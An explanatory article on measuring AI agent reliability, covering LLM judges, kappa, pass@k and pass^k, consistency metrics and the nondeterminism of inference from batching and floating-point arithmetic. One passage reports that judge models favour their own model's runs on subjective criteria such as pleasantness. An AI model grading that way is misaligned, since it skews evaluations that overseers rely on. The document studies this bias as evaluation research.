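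At a release gate, rejecting a successful run wastes an engineer's afternoon, but accepting a failed one may let the failure reach customers, so a gate needs high precision more than high recall. Wang and colleagues combined six judging methods to achieve this. Passing a run when at least three methods approved gave 90.0% precision and 93.3% recall. Requiring five approvals raised precision to 95.1% but lowered recall to 67.4%.

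The model behind the judge also affects which mistakes it makes. Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of 48 such runs were successes that the judges rejected, often because they relied on the last screenshot and missed something completed earlier. With Qwen, 71 of 78 were failures that the judges accepted. Typically the agent had finished only part of the task or ignored a condition, for example by choosing a car park that wasn't the nearest. Changing the judge model may therefore change an agent's measured pass rate even if the agent stays the same.

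An agent's path may be harder for judges to grade than its success. Lù and colleagues also had people mark runs in which the agent took unnecessary actions that could have side effects. GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, was right only about 7% of the time when it reported such actions.

Human annotators also disagree with each other. Pairs gave the same label 88.4% of the time on the phone runs and 89.3% on a sample of the web runs. Wang and colleagues' most accurate judge, built on Gemini 3 Flash, matched the final human label on 90.9% of runs. The comparison isn't exact, because the annotators discussed their disagreements before settling on the final label, but it suggests that a good judge can decide simply whether a run succeeded almost as well as one careful person.

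### Agreement by chance

A high agreement rate with experts doesn't necessarily show that a judge can catch failures. If experts consider 90 of 100 recorded runs successful, a judge that passes every run will agree with them 90% of the time and miss all 10 failures.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each verdict. Perfect agreement gives κ = 1. For the judge that passes everything, pₒ and pₑ are both 0.9, so κ = 0. Regression suites are especially prone to this problem because nearly every run in them passes. To calibrate a judge for such a suite, a team has to add runs known to have failed.

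Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models on three sets of questions and collected about 541,000 verdicts. The judges mostly compared pairs of written answers, so the results apply only partly to agent trajectories. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of questions with human preferences, a judge that agreed with people 85% of the time had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.48.

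Kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement, and chance alone can't explain a gap that large. If people chose evenly between "first", "second" and "tie", chance agreement would be a third, and raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of about 0.78. Norman and colleagues left out the pairs that people had called ties when they calculated raw agreement, and ties probably account for much of the remaining gap. Their advice to report kappa is still sound, but the same gap shouldn't be assumed for judges in general.

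A judge's performance on one kind of material also poorly predicted its performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but the second-lowest on JudgeBench, where the questions have objectively correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.875 on JudgeBench.

### Inconsistency and bias

A judge can give different verdicts on the same material. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured 86% consistency for a single judge across repeated trials at temperature 1, a setting that leaves the model's choice of words fairly random. Different judge models agreed only 76% of the time. Norman and colleagues used temperature 0, which removes most of that randomness, and still found some variation, more on hard questions than on easy ones.

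Voting reduces random variation in a judge's verdicts, but it doesn't correct a consistent error. If a judge passes a particular run 90% of the time, the majority of five independent verdicts will be a pass about 99% of the time. If the run should fail, voting therefore raises the chance of a wrong grade from 90% to about 99%.

The same problem limits what a team can learn from running the judge repeatedly. Of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested for repeatability, Qwen 3 8B scored highest, at 0.992 out of 1. It also had the strongest position bias, a tendency to prefer the answer in one position regardless of content. It chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, while an unbiased judge would do so 50% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a milder version. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend presenting every pair in both orders, running at least three repeats,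 and using at least two kinds of test material. They found almost no preference for longer answers, a common complaint about earlier judges.

A team also can't always blame human inconsistency when a judge disagrees with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 written answers, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.967. A judge that disagrees with ratings this consistent is probably wrong.

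### AgentLens

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test suite that Explyt runs nightly on its own coding assistant. The suite uses both coded checks and an LLM judge for grading. Its 16 scenarios come mainly from interviews in which programmers described their recent work. Each scenario has two versions, in which a language model plays either a neutral or an irritable user, making 32 test points.

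Each run gets six scores. One is formal verification, a set of coded checks, mostly on the project's final state, such as whether its tests pass and whether the agent left other files alone. The run passes only if every check does. The other five scores come from an LLM judge, GPT-5.4, and cover the end result, compliance with instructions, avoidable mistakes, tool use and how pleasant the agent was to work with. The quality index is the plain average of the six, on a scale from 0 to 100.

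The coded checks and the index rank agents differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, had the best formal pass rate at 90.6%, but its index was 70.1. Claude Opus 4.7 in Explyt's harness passed 81.2% and had the highest index, 81.5.

The judge also writes a review that cites the steps behind each score, which helped explain some numbers that would otherwise have been misleading. Kimi K2.6 came last with an index of 28.1, but the judge found that most of its failed tool calls resulted from malformed inputs, which Podivilov and colleagues attribute to a fault at the company serving the model. In a regression run, the judge identified a crash when the agent called several tools at once, which was barely visible in the final answer.

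To measure how much the results vary, the team ran an unchanged agent, built on the mid-range model GLM-5.1, five times. The index hardly moved, with a mean of 67.28 and a standard deviation of 0.94. Underneath, the individual tests were much less steady:

| Formal passes in five runs | Test points |
|---|---|
| 5 | 15 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 |

Sixteen of the 32 points were flaky. These counts imply that in two of the five runs picked at random, about four points on average would pass in the earlier run and fail in the later one. A gate that treated every such change as a regression would keep blocking an unchanged agent.

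Formal verification accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the index, the judge's score for avoidable mistakes for 18.1% and its score for the end result for 16.2%. Formal verification is a coded check, which should give the same verdict every time on a fixed final state. Its large share therefore suggests that the final states differed, with the agent finishing the job in some runs and not in others. Running the agent more often would at least measure that variation, while grading each run more often would not reduce it.

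The split is limited evidence about judges. A formal check can only be 0 or 1, while a judge can award a half, so the formal score tends to swing further for the same change in behaviour. And since every repeat produced a new trajectory, the judge's share mixes real differences between runs with the judge's own inconsistency. To separate them, a team would have to save one trajectory and have the judge grade it many times. Coded checks have the same problem, because a project's own tests can be flaky. The results also come from only one model, which the team chose because it was unreliable enough to show variation.

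Repeating the runs with the same judge can't reveal a bias that the judge applies every time. To look for such a bias, Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judge the same pairs of runs, with one run from each model in every pair. The judges chose different winners in 23% of 157 comparisons. In 18%, each preferred its own model's run, and in 5%, each preferred the other's. On pleasantness, the most subjective criterion, each judge preferred its own model's run in 11 comparisons and the other's in none. Both judges still preferred GPT-5.5 overall. Wang and colleagues found no self-preference when judges decided only whether a phone task had succeeded, and Qwen was harsher on failed runs by its own model family. Self-preference may therefore affect subjective judgments more than factual ones, though two studies are too few to be sure.

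Swapping the order of the two runs made little difference to AgentLens's comparisons. Podivilov and colleagues haven't yet published a proper comparison of its judge with human graders. In small informal trials, the judge agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. The team also points out that grading a long coding session by hand is exhausting and prone to error.

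## How is reliability measured over repeated trials?

Half of Explyt's 32 test points gave mixed results over five runs of the same agent, but the average pass rate of 72.5% doesn't show this. An agent that passed the same 23 points every time and always failed the other nine would have nearly the same average, and so would an agent that had a 72.5% chance of passing each point and could fail any of them.

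Two measures, pass@k and pass^k, separate such agents. Both require several trials of each task.

### pass@k and pass^k

pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials of a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. It comes from research on programs written by language models, where Chen and colleagues used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). It suits that work because a developer can test a program before using it. If one of ten attempts passes the tests, the developer keeps that one and throws the other nine away.

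A shop needs its agent to handle every refund correctly, not just one in ten. τ-bench (Yao et al., 2024) therefore introduced pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the probability that all k trials of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. With k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level.

To estimate them, a team runs each task m times and counts the successes, c. Suppose it then picks k of the m recorded trials at random. There are C(m, k) ways to do this, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. Of these, C(c, k) contain only successes and C(m − c, k) contain only failures. Hence:

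pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(m − c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

These estimates are unbiased, meaning they would average out to the true values if the team repeated the whole test many times with independent trials. Using (c/m)^k for each task instead would overestimate pass^k on average. For a task with a true success rate of 50%, tried three times, the chance of three successes is 12.5%, but (c/m)³ averages 25%. Raising c/m to a power in effect counts the same successful trial more than once, and picking k different trials avoids this.

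### Two agents with the same average

Suppose a team runs two agents ten times on every task. Agent A succeeds in 7 of the 10 runs on each task. Agent B always succeeds on 70% of the tasks and never on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.70.

If three of agent A's ten trials are picked at random, the chance that all three are successes is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8, or about 0.29, and the chance that all three are failures is 3/10 × 2/9 × 1/8, or less than 0.01. Agent B's figures are the same for every k. The table also includes figures for Explyt's agent, calculated from its five runs.

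| Agent | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 | pass@1 cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Explyt's | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

Which of A and B is better depends on whether anything checks the work before it takes effect. If the agents write programs and good tests exist, A is much better, because a developer can run it three times and keep a version that passes, while rerunning B doesn't help.

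If the agents issue refunds directly and each customer gets one attempt, both fail 30% of customers. Most shops would still prefer B, because they can learn which requests it can't handle and send those to a person. They can't do this with A, because it will eventually fail on every kind of request.

### Why not raise the average to the power k?

An agent with a 70% chance on every task has a 0.7³ chance of three successes in a row, or about 34%. That calculation is correct only if every task has the same success rate. For agent B it gives less than half the true figure. In general, if the average success rate is a and trials are independent, then:

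a^k ≤ pass^k ≤ a

pass^k equals the lower limit when all tasks are equally hard for the agent, and the upper limit when the agent always or never succeeds on each one. (Agent A's 0.29 is slightly below the lower limit because it is an estimate from ten trials. Exactly seven successes on every task is a more even result than chance would normally produce.)

The first τ-bench results show how large the error can be. The benchmark has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The shop's records cover 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent has 15 tools, seven of which can change the records. A simulated customer, played by GPT-4 in the original version, follows an instruction the agent never sees.

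In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more, and she asks for both amounts. The instruction also describes her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The agent passes if returning the bottle is the only change to the records and its messages contain both "54.04" and "41.64". Because the customer's wording varies between trials, pass^k measures whether an agent can handle the same request across several different conversations.

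In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of trials on the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. Yao and colleagues rightly treated this steep fall as evidence of inconsistency. However, if every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been only about 2% (0.61^8). GPT-4o must therefore have succeeded almost every time on a sizeable group of tasks, which the average alone does not show.

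### Four dimensions of reliability

pass^k still reduces each trial to a success or a failure. Pan and colleagues, who are reliability engineers, want "all-of-k" success to count only trials that also leave the records correct and cause no collateral damage. They call mean task success the least informative form of evidence, partly because it hides how severe the failures were.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a broader scheme based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It has twelve measures, each from 0 to 1, under four headings:

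- Consistency: does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task?
- Robustness: does it still succeed when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user rephrases the request?
- Predictability: does its stated confidence match its results?
- Safety: how often does it break rules, and how much harm results?

Outcome consistency uses the share of successful trials on each task, p̂. Over T tasks:

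C_out = (1/T) × Σ (2p̂ − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if its trials all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. Agent A scores 0.16 and agent B scores 1. An agent that fails every trial also scores 1, and if it improves to five successes in ten on each task, its score drops to 0. A gate that used this measure alone could therefore reject an agent for improving. pass^k doesn't have this problem, since extra successes never lower it.

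The Princeton team reports on its public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, that it has corrected this formula. The preprint's version scored every task whose trials didn't all agree as 0, so its outcome-consistency figures aren't comparable with those in the final paper.

Two further measures compare the trajectories of every pair of trials of the same task. One looks at how often the agent takes each type of action:

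C_traj^d = 1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence

This divergence measures how much two sets of proportions differ, from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with nothing in common. The other measure takes account of order:

C_traj^s = 1 − average (edit distance ÷ length of the longer sequence)

The edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other. Suppose one trial goes `verify_identity` → `get_order` → `get_refund_policy` → `issue_refund`. A second trial might differ from it in either of these ways:

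| Second trial | By frequency (C_traj^d) | By order (C_traj^s) |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the policy before the order | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Reads the order twice in a row | 0.98 | 0.80 |

A fourth consistency measure covers variation in cost, time and the number of calls.

Fault robustness compares the success rate when some tool calls fail with the ordinary success rate:

R_fault = min(success rate with faults ÷ ordinary success rate, 1)

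An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, as does one whose rate falls from 20% to 18%. The same kind of ratio measures robustness to paraphrase and to changed data formats.

Safety is 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity. The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because serious violations are rare and an average would hide them. An agent that behaves well on 99 tasks and deletes a database on the hundredth would get a safety score of 0.99, which would probably raise its overall score if it were included. All 15 agents on the dashboard score higher on safety than on overall reliability, so including safety would have raised every agent's overall score. The team treats any decline in safety as a separate hard constraint.

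### Fifteen models over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They tested the models on 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks, excluding the rest because other researchers had found errors in them. They also used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require an assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps.

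Each agent attempted each task five times. The team set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it. It then tested the agents with injected faults, altered data formats and five paraphrases of each task. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases in the style of hurried users, such as "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

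The way the score is built accounts for some of this. On the dashboard, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Robustness makes up a third of the score and is at least 0.84 for every agent, which leaves little room for improvement. Outcome consistency gives a somewhat better picture of progress. It is between 0.81 and 0.87 for the four most accurate agents, and between 0.55 and 0.80 for the other eleven. (The 0.80 belongs to the least accurate agent of all, which mostly fails consistently.)

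Even agents with better scores can vary considerably between trials. One agent has an accuracy of 80.0% and an outcome consistency of 0.85. With five trials per task, that consistency means that between 16% and 23% of tasks had mixed results. If the agent had succeeded in exactly four of five trials on every task, its consistency would have been 0.36. The higher score means that it mostly fails on the same tasks each time, so it resembles agent B more than agent A.

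The team also found that agents chose similar actions across trials but took them in different orders. All 15 agents score higher by frequency than by order, with gaps of 0.09 to 0.19. These gaps are weaker evidence of reordering than they appear, because one repeated call in the shop example produces a gap of 0.18 with no reordering.

Robustness to paraphrase varied much more between models than robustness to faults. On the dashboard, robustness to paraphrase ranges from 0.76 to 0.96, while 12 of the 15 agents score at least 0.95 for robustness to faults. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models handle technical failures but have trouble with rewording.

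The fault test was fairly gentle, though. It triggered a fault on 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. About 10.5% of faults would outlast all three retries, so an agent would see an error on only about 2% of its calls. In about four in five trials with ten calls, it would see no errors. The team acknowledges that its tests cover only some of the disruptions that agents meet in practice.

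To measure predictability, the team asked each agent after every task how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning that they succeeded on closer to 80% of the tasks they rated at 80%. On GAIA, however, their confidence scores weren't noticeably better at separating successes from failures. For example, agents A and B would both be perfectly calibrated if they reported 70% after every task. Agent A has the same chance of success on every task, so it can't give a more informative score. Agent B could have reported 100% on the tasks it can do and 0% on the others, so a shop that relied on its score of 70% wouldn't know which tasks B can do.

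The dashboard doesn't cover the current generation of models. In late November 2026, the newest models on it were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all released that April or May. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. It isn't known whether this is also true of the GPT-6 and Claude Fable models.

### The same tools with different arguments

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) looked more closely at what changes between trials. Six older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, each attempted 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1, for 1,140 trials in total. The 10 simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

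Yagubyan measured the order of tool calls with the same formula as C_traj^s, and the average was 0.87. For arguments, he divided the number of values that two calls shared by the number of distinct values across the two. If an agent refunds $60 on order 1182 in one trial and $66 in another, the calls share one of three distinct values and score 0.33. The average argument score across the study was 0.69. The agents' final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

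The agents Yagubyan tested mostly called the same tools in the same order, whereas Rabanser and colleagues found that order varied. On the Princeton dashboard, the scores for order range from 0.58 to 0.78, even though that team used a lower temperature. Task length probably explains most of the difference. Yagubyan's easy tasks took about two tool calls and his hard ones about three, which leaves little to reorder. He also found that 60% of first differences occurred in the first two steps, and suggests monitoring only those. The short tasks weaken that recommendation, because two steps are most of a three-call trial.

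Yagubyan found that consistency in the choice of tools was associated with success. Combinations of model and task with an order score above 0.90 were correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for those below it. Consistency of tool arguments had no significant relationship with success, and he concludes that variation in arguments is harmless.

That conclusion is too strong, since the refund for the headphones failed because of an argument. Some of the variation was harmless, such as "Alice" in one trial and "alice" in another. But the grading checked only selected arguments, often with loose patterns, so differences in the unchecked arguments couldn't turn a success into a failure.

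Vague requests reduced consistency more than the choice of model did. The argument score was 0.52 on vague tasks such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow" and 0.72 on clearly specified ones. Yagubyan advises teams to clarify the task before switching models. Only four of the tasks were vague, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A shop can't rewrite its customers' requests, but it can include some vague ones in its test suite.

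### Easy questions, sixteen times in a row

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a harsher test of consistency that covers the most recent models, although it doesn't involve agents. It gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The models answered in a single message without tools. The questions come in 136 families of four, and those within a family differ slightly in wording, names or layout.

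Each model answered every question six times. The strictest score is the probability that four answers to each question in a family, 16 in all, are correct. With c₁ to c₄ as the number of correct answers to the four questions:

family pass^4 = product over the four questions of C(cⱼ, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On family pass^4 they averaged 85.8%.

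| Model | One try | Same question, four times | Whole family, 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra hardly varied when it answered the same question again. Its score fell to 92.4% mainly because getting one question consistently wrong was enough to fail a family of four. If its errors had been random, it would have passed only about 70% of families (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times and half from questions with mixed results. The drop from 96–98% to 86% therefore reflects both consistent errors and randomness.

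The questions also aren't a fair sample of everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong. About 73% of the wrong answers were visual perception errors, which matter more to an agent that works from screenshots than to one that reads a database. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but the team didn't test people on the variants or on repeated attempts, so it's unknown how a person would do on 16 in a row.

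### Does enough capability make these measures redundant?

Improving an agent's accuracy does not necessarily make it reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, but point out that real agents are far from that limit.

Even agents with success rates near 100% need to be measured over repeated trials. With an average success rate of 99%, pass^10, the chance that all ten trials succeed, can be anywhere from 90% to 99%, and pass^100 can be anywhere from 37% to 99%. A shop that handles the same kind of refund a hundred times a week would want to know where its agent falls in that range. On Humanity's First Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4.

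Long tasks also keep agents from reaching the limit, since every step is another chance to fail. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks that involved one or several business applications and usually took more than 100 steps. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 43.9% of the available credit for partial progress but fully completed only 3.8% of the tasks. Newer models may well do better, so these results are weak evidence of what agents can do now, but they show how far apart partial and complete success can be on long tasks.

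The objection is partly right about rankings. Ranking the 18 models in Humanity's First Exam by single-try accuracy instead of family pass^4 swaps only two pairs of neighbours, so a team that just wants to pick the best model for simple questions could skip the repeated trials. Accuracy and reliability rankings may differ more for agents. On Princeton's dashboard, an agent with 27.6% accuracy has a higher reliability score than one with 52.8% accuracy, which also shows that a high reliability score doesn't make an agent useful.

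### Varied paths and varied results

Consistency isn't always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time. An agent that knows several routes to a goal may also cope better when one is blocked. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and they suggest this could be because larger models have more ways to solve a problem. They say teams can leave trajectory consistency out of the score where it doesn't suit the application.

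Release gates should leave out trajectory consistency by default, because a new version that behaves differently isn't necessarily worse. The metric is still useful as a warning. If it drops sharply after an update, somebody should read the transcripts, and Yagubyan's results suggest they will sometimes find missing steps.

It is much harder to defend an agent that reaches different results on the same task than one that reaches the same result by different steps. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that receives the same refund request five times under the same policy, approves it three times and denies it twice. Treating customers with identical claims differently could expose the airline to legal action as well as complaints.

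## Why does the same model act differently each time?

An agent given exactly the same text five times may approve a refund claim three times and deny it twice. Some of this variation is deliberate, because most systems pick each word partly at random. The rest comes mainly from the way computers add numbers, and it remains after a tester turns off the randomness.

### Picking the next token

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step with the longer text.

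Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through the arithmetic for a refund agent with four options, simplified to one token each. With scores z₁ to z₄ and a setting called temperature, T, the probability of option i is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(zⱼ ÷ T) over all four options

| Option | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
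| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask a question | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

Lowering the temperature makes the model more likely to pick the highest-scoring token. The formula doesn't work at T = 0, so software instead picks the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

At higher temperatures the software draws a number between 0 and 1. At T = 1, a draw below 0.637 means looking up the order, a draw from 0.637 to 0.839 means escalating, and so on. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that computes its sequence of numbers from a starting number called the seed. With the same seed and the same probabilities, the software picks the same tokens again, even though it samples at random.

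### Why temperature zero is not enough

The probabilities don't always stay the same. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of an addition can change its result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits:

- (1,230 + 4) + 4 = 1,230, because 1,234 rounds to 1,230 and the second 4 disappears in the same way.
- 1,230 + (4 + 4) = 1,240, because 1,238 rounds to 1,240.

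*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the order of addition can change the result in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027, then 1, gives about 1.0078, but adding 0.0016 and 1, then 0.0027, gives exactly 1. In a 32-bit format, both orders give the same answer.

A model calculates its scores by adding up long lists of numbers, and adding them in a different order can change the scores slightly. This usually has no effect, but it can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. In one pair of runs that Yuan and colleagues recorded, greedy decoding picked "know" in the first run (49.75%, against 43.91% for "have") and "have" in the second (46.65%, against 46.64% for "know").

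Repeating the same matrix multiplication on a graphics chip 1,000 times gives the same result down to the last digit. On this evidence, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, rejects a common explanation for why a model's output varies in ordinary use. That explanation is that the chip does many additions at once and combines the results in whatever order they finish.

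The lab's explanation is batching. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Each of the chip's cores can handle a whole sum by itself when the batch is large, but this would leave some cores idle when the batch is small. The software then splits long sums between several cores and combines the parts, which changes the order of the additions. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is, even though no information passes between users' requests.

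A system is batch-invariant if the output for one request doesn't depend on which other requests share its batch. Most servers aren't batch-invariant, though they are deterministic in the sense that the same batch always gives the same results. Users can't control what else is in the batch, so the same request can produce different outputs.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much such differences can affect test scores by running models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a set of 2024 competition maths problems, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in the 32-bit format. That is an extreme case, partly because the competition has only 30 problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points.

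### Eighty answers to one question

Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B, a model anyone can download, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The answers diverged further after that.

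The lab fixed this by rewriting the routines that add up long lists so that they use the same order at every batch size. It had to do this for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens). Suppose attention has to cover 1,000 earlier tokens. Standard software splits them evenly into as many parts as it needs to keep the chip busy, for example four parts of 250. The new version always cuts after every 256 tokens, leaving a last part of 232, so the cuts fall in the same places no matter how busy the server is.

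With these routines, all 1,000 answers were identical.

### The price of exact repetition

The fix makes a server slower. In the lab's speed test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention routine.

Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported a faster version for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. Deterministic mode slowed SGLang by an average of 34.35% with the two faster attention routines. In LMSYS's hardest test of whether outputs repeat, one prompt produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials in normal mode and a single output in deterministic mode. LMSYS still recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

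SGLang's deterministic mode slows down every request in a batch, even if only one of them needs an exact repeat. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, describe a method that avoids this:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the ordinary, fast way.
2. It runs those tokens through the model again in a block of fixed size. The size never changes, so the order of addition doesn't either, and this check always gives the same result.
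3. If the two versions agree, the server releases the tokens. If they don't, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the next one from the check, and continues from there.

Checking is much more efficient than generating, because a model can process existing tokens in parallel but must generate new ones one at a time. Mismatches are also fairly rare. On 4,096 chat requests that all needed exact repetition, the server went back 96 times and regenerated 0.32% of the tokens. On requests with long documents, the worst case, it went back 3,351 times and regenerated about 11%.

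The three teams report cost in different ways. The table converts everything to extra time for the same work:

| Method and test | Extra time |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, first version | 112% |
| Thinking Machines Lab, improved attention | 62% |
| SGLang, tested by LMSYS | 24% to 55% |
| SGLang, tested by Gond and colleagues | 32% to 56% |
| SGLang, when 1 of 11 requests needs exact repetition | 124% |
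| LLM-42, when 1 of 11 requests needs exact repetition | 2% |

The workloads and chips differ, so the rows don't show a precise trend. LLM-42's 2% figure is also most relevant to a company that mixes a few test requests with customer traffic. In a test suite, every request may need to repeat exactly. Under that condition, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other. For a suite that runs overnight, even 50% more running time is probably acceptable.

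### What users of hosted models can control

These methods help only people who run the model themselves. Many companies use a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers, so they can't choose the batch or the routines.

Some suppliers let users set a seed. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* says this makes outputs "(mostly) deterministic". OpenAI also returns a system fingerprint, which it describes as identifying the current combination of model weights, infrastructure and configuration. Outputs may change when the fingerprint does, but Microsoft cautions that responses can still vary when the seed and fingerprint are both the same. Changes in batch size are a likely reason.

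Some newer models no longer let developers set the temperature. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists this restriction for GPT-6 Astra. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many suppliers' models, lists it for Claude Opus 4.7, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists it for Claude 5 Sonnet. OpenRouter ignores the setting for these models, so an old test that sets the temperature to zero may keep running without the setting taking effect.

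Users can usually choose a specific model version, which is called pinning. This protects them from changes behind names such as `chat-latest`, which OpenAI pointed to a new model in August, October and November 2026. But a supplier can also change how it runs a model without changing the name. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later it fixed a bug that had made both worse at understanding images, without renaming either model. OpenAI announced the fix and advised people who use images to rerun their evaluations. If a supplier makes such a change without announcing it, a team can detect it only by running the same tasks regularly and comparing the results.

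A team that runs a downloadable model on its own servers can keep the same model files, software and chips for as long as it likes. Even then, Hydari and Iqbal point out, fixing the random seed doesn't stop a web page or database row from changing.

### From one token to a different trajectory

A changed token becomes part of the input for the next token, so small differences tend to grow. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through a small model twice, first individually and then in changing batches. The paired outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most then differed again almost immediately.

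In an agent, two tool calls, such as `lookup_order` and `escalate_case`, can differ by only a few tokens. The calls return different results, and from then on the model is responding to a different situation.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of an agent that had to add a method to Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Both runs were at temperature zero and produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. One then continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

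A single pair of runs can't show that this one phrase caused the failure, because many later tokens also differed and any of them could have led to the misplaced code. Restarting the agent many times from each phrase would show whether the choice of phrase affected the agent's chance of failing.

### Sixty thousand trajectories

The Django runs come from the largest of these studies, in which Bjarnason and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in real software projects. The agent changes the code, and automated tests check whether the problem is solved. No simulated customer takes part, so the variation can't come from one.

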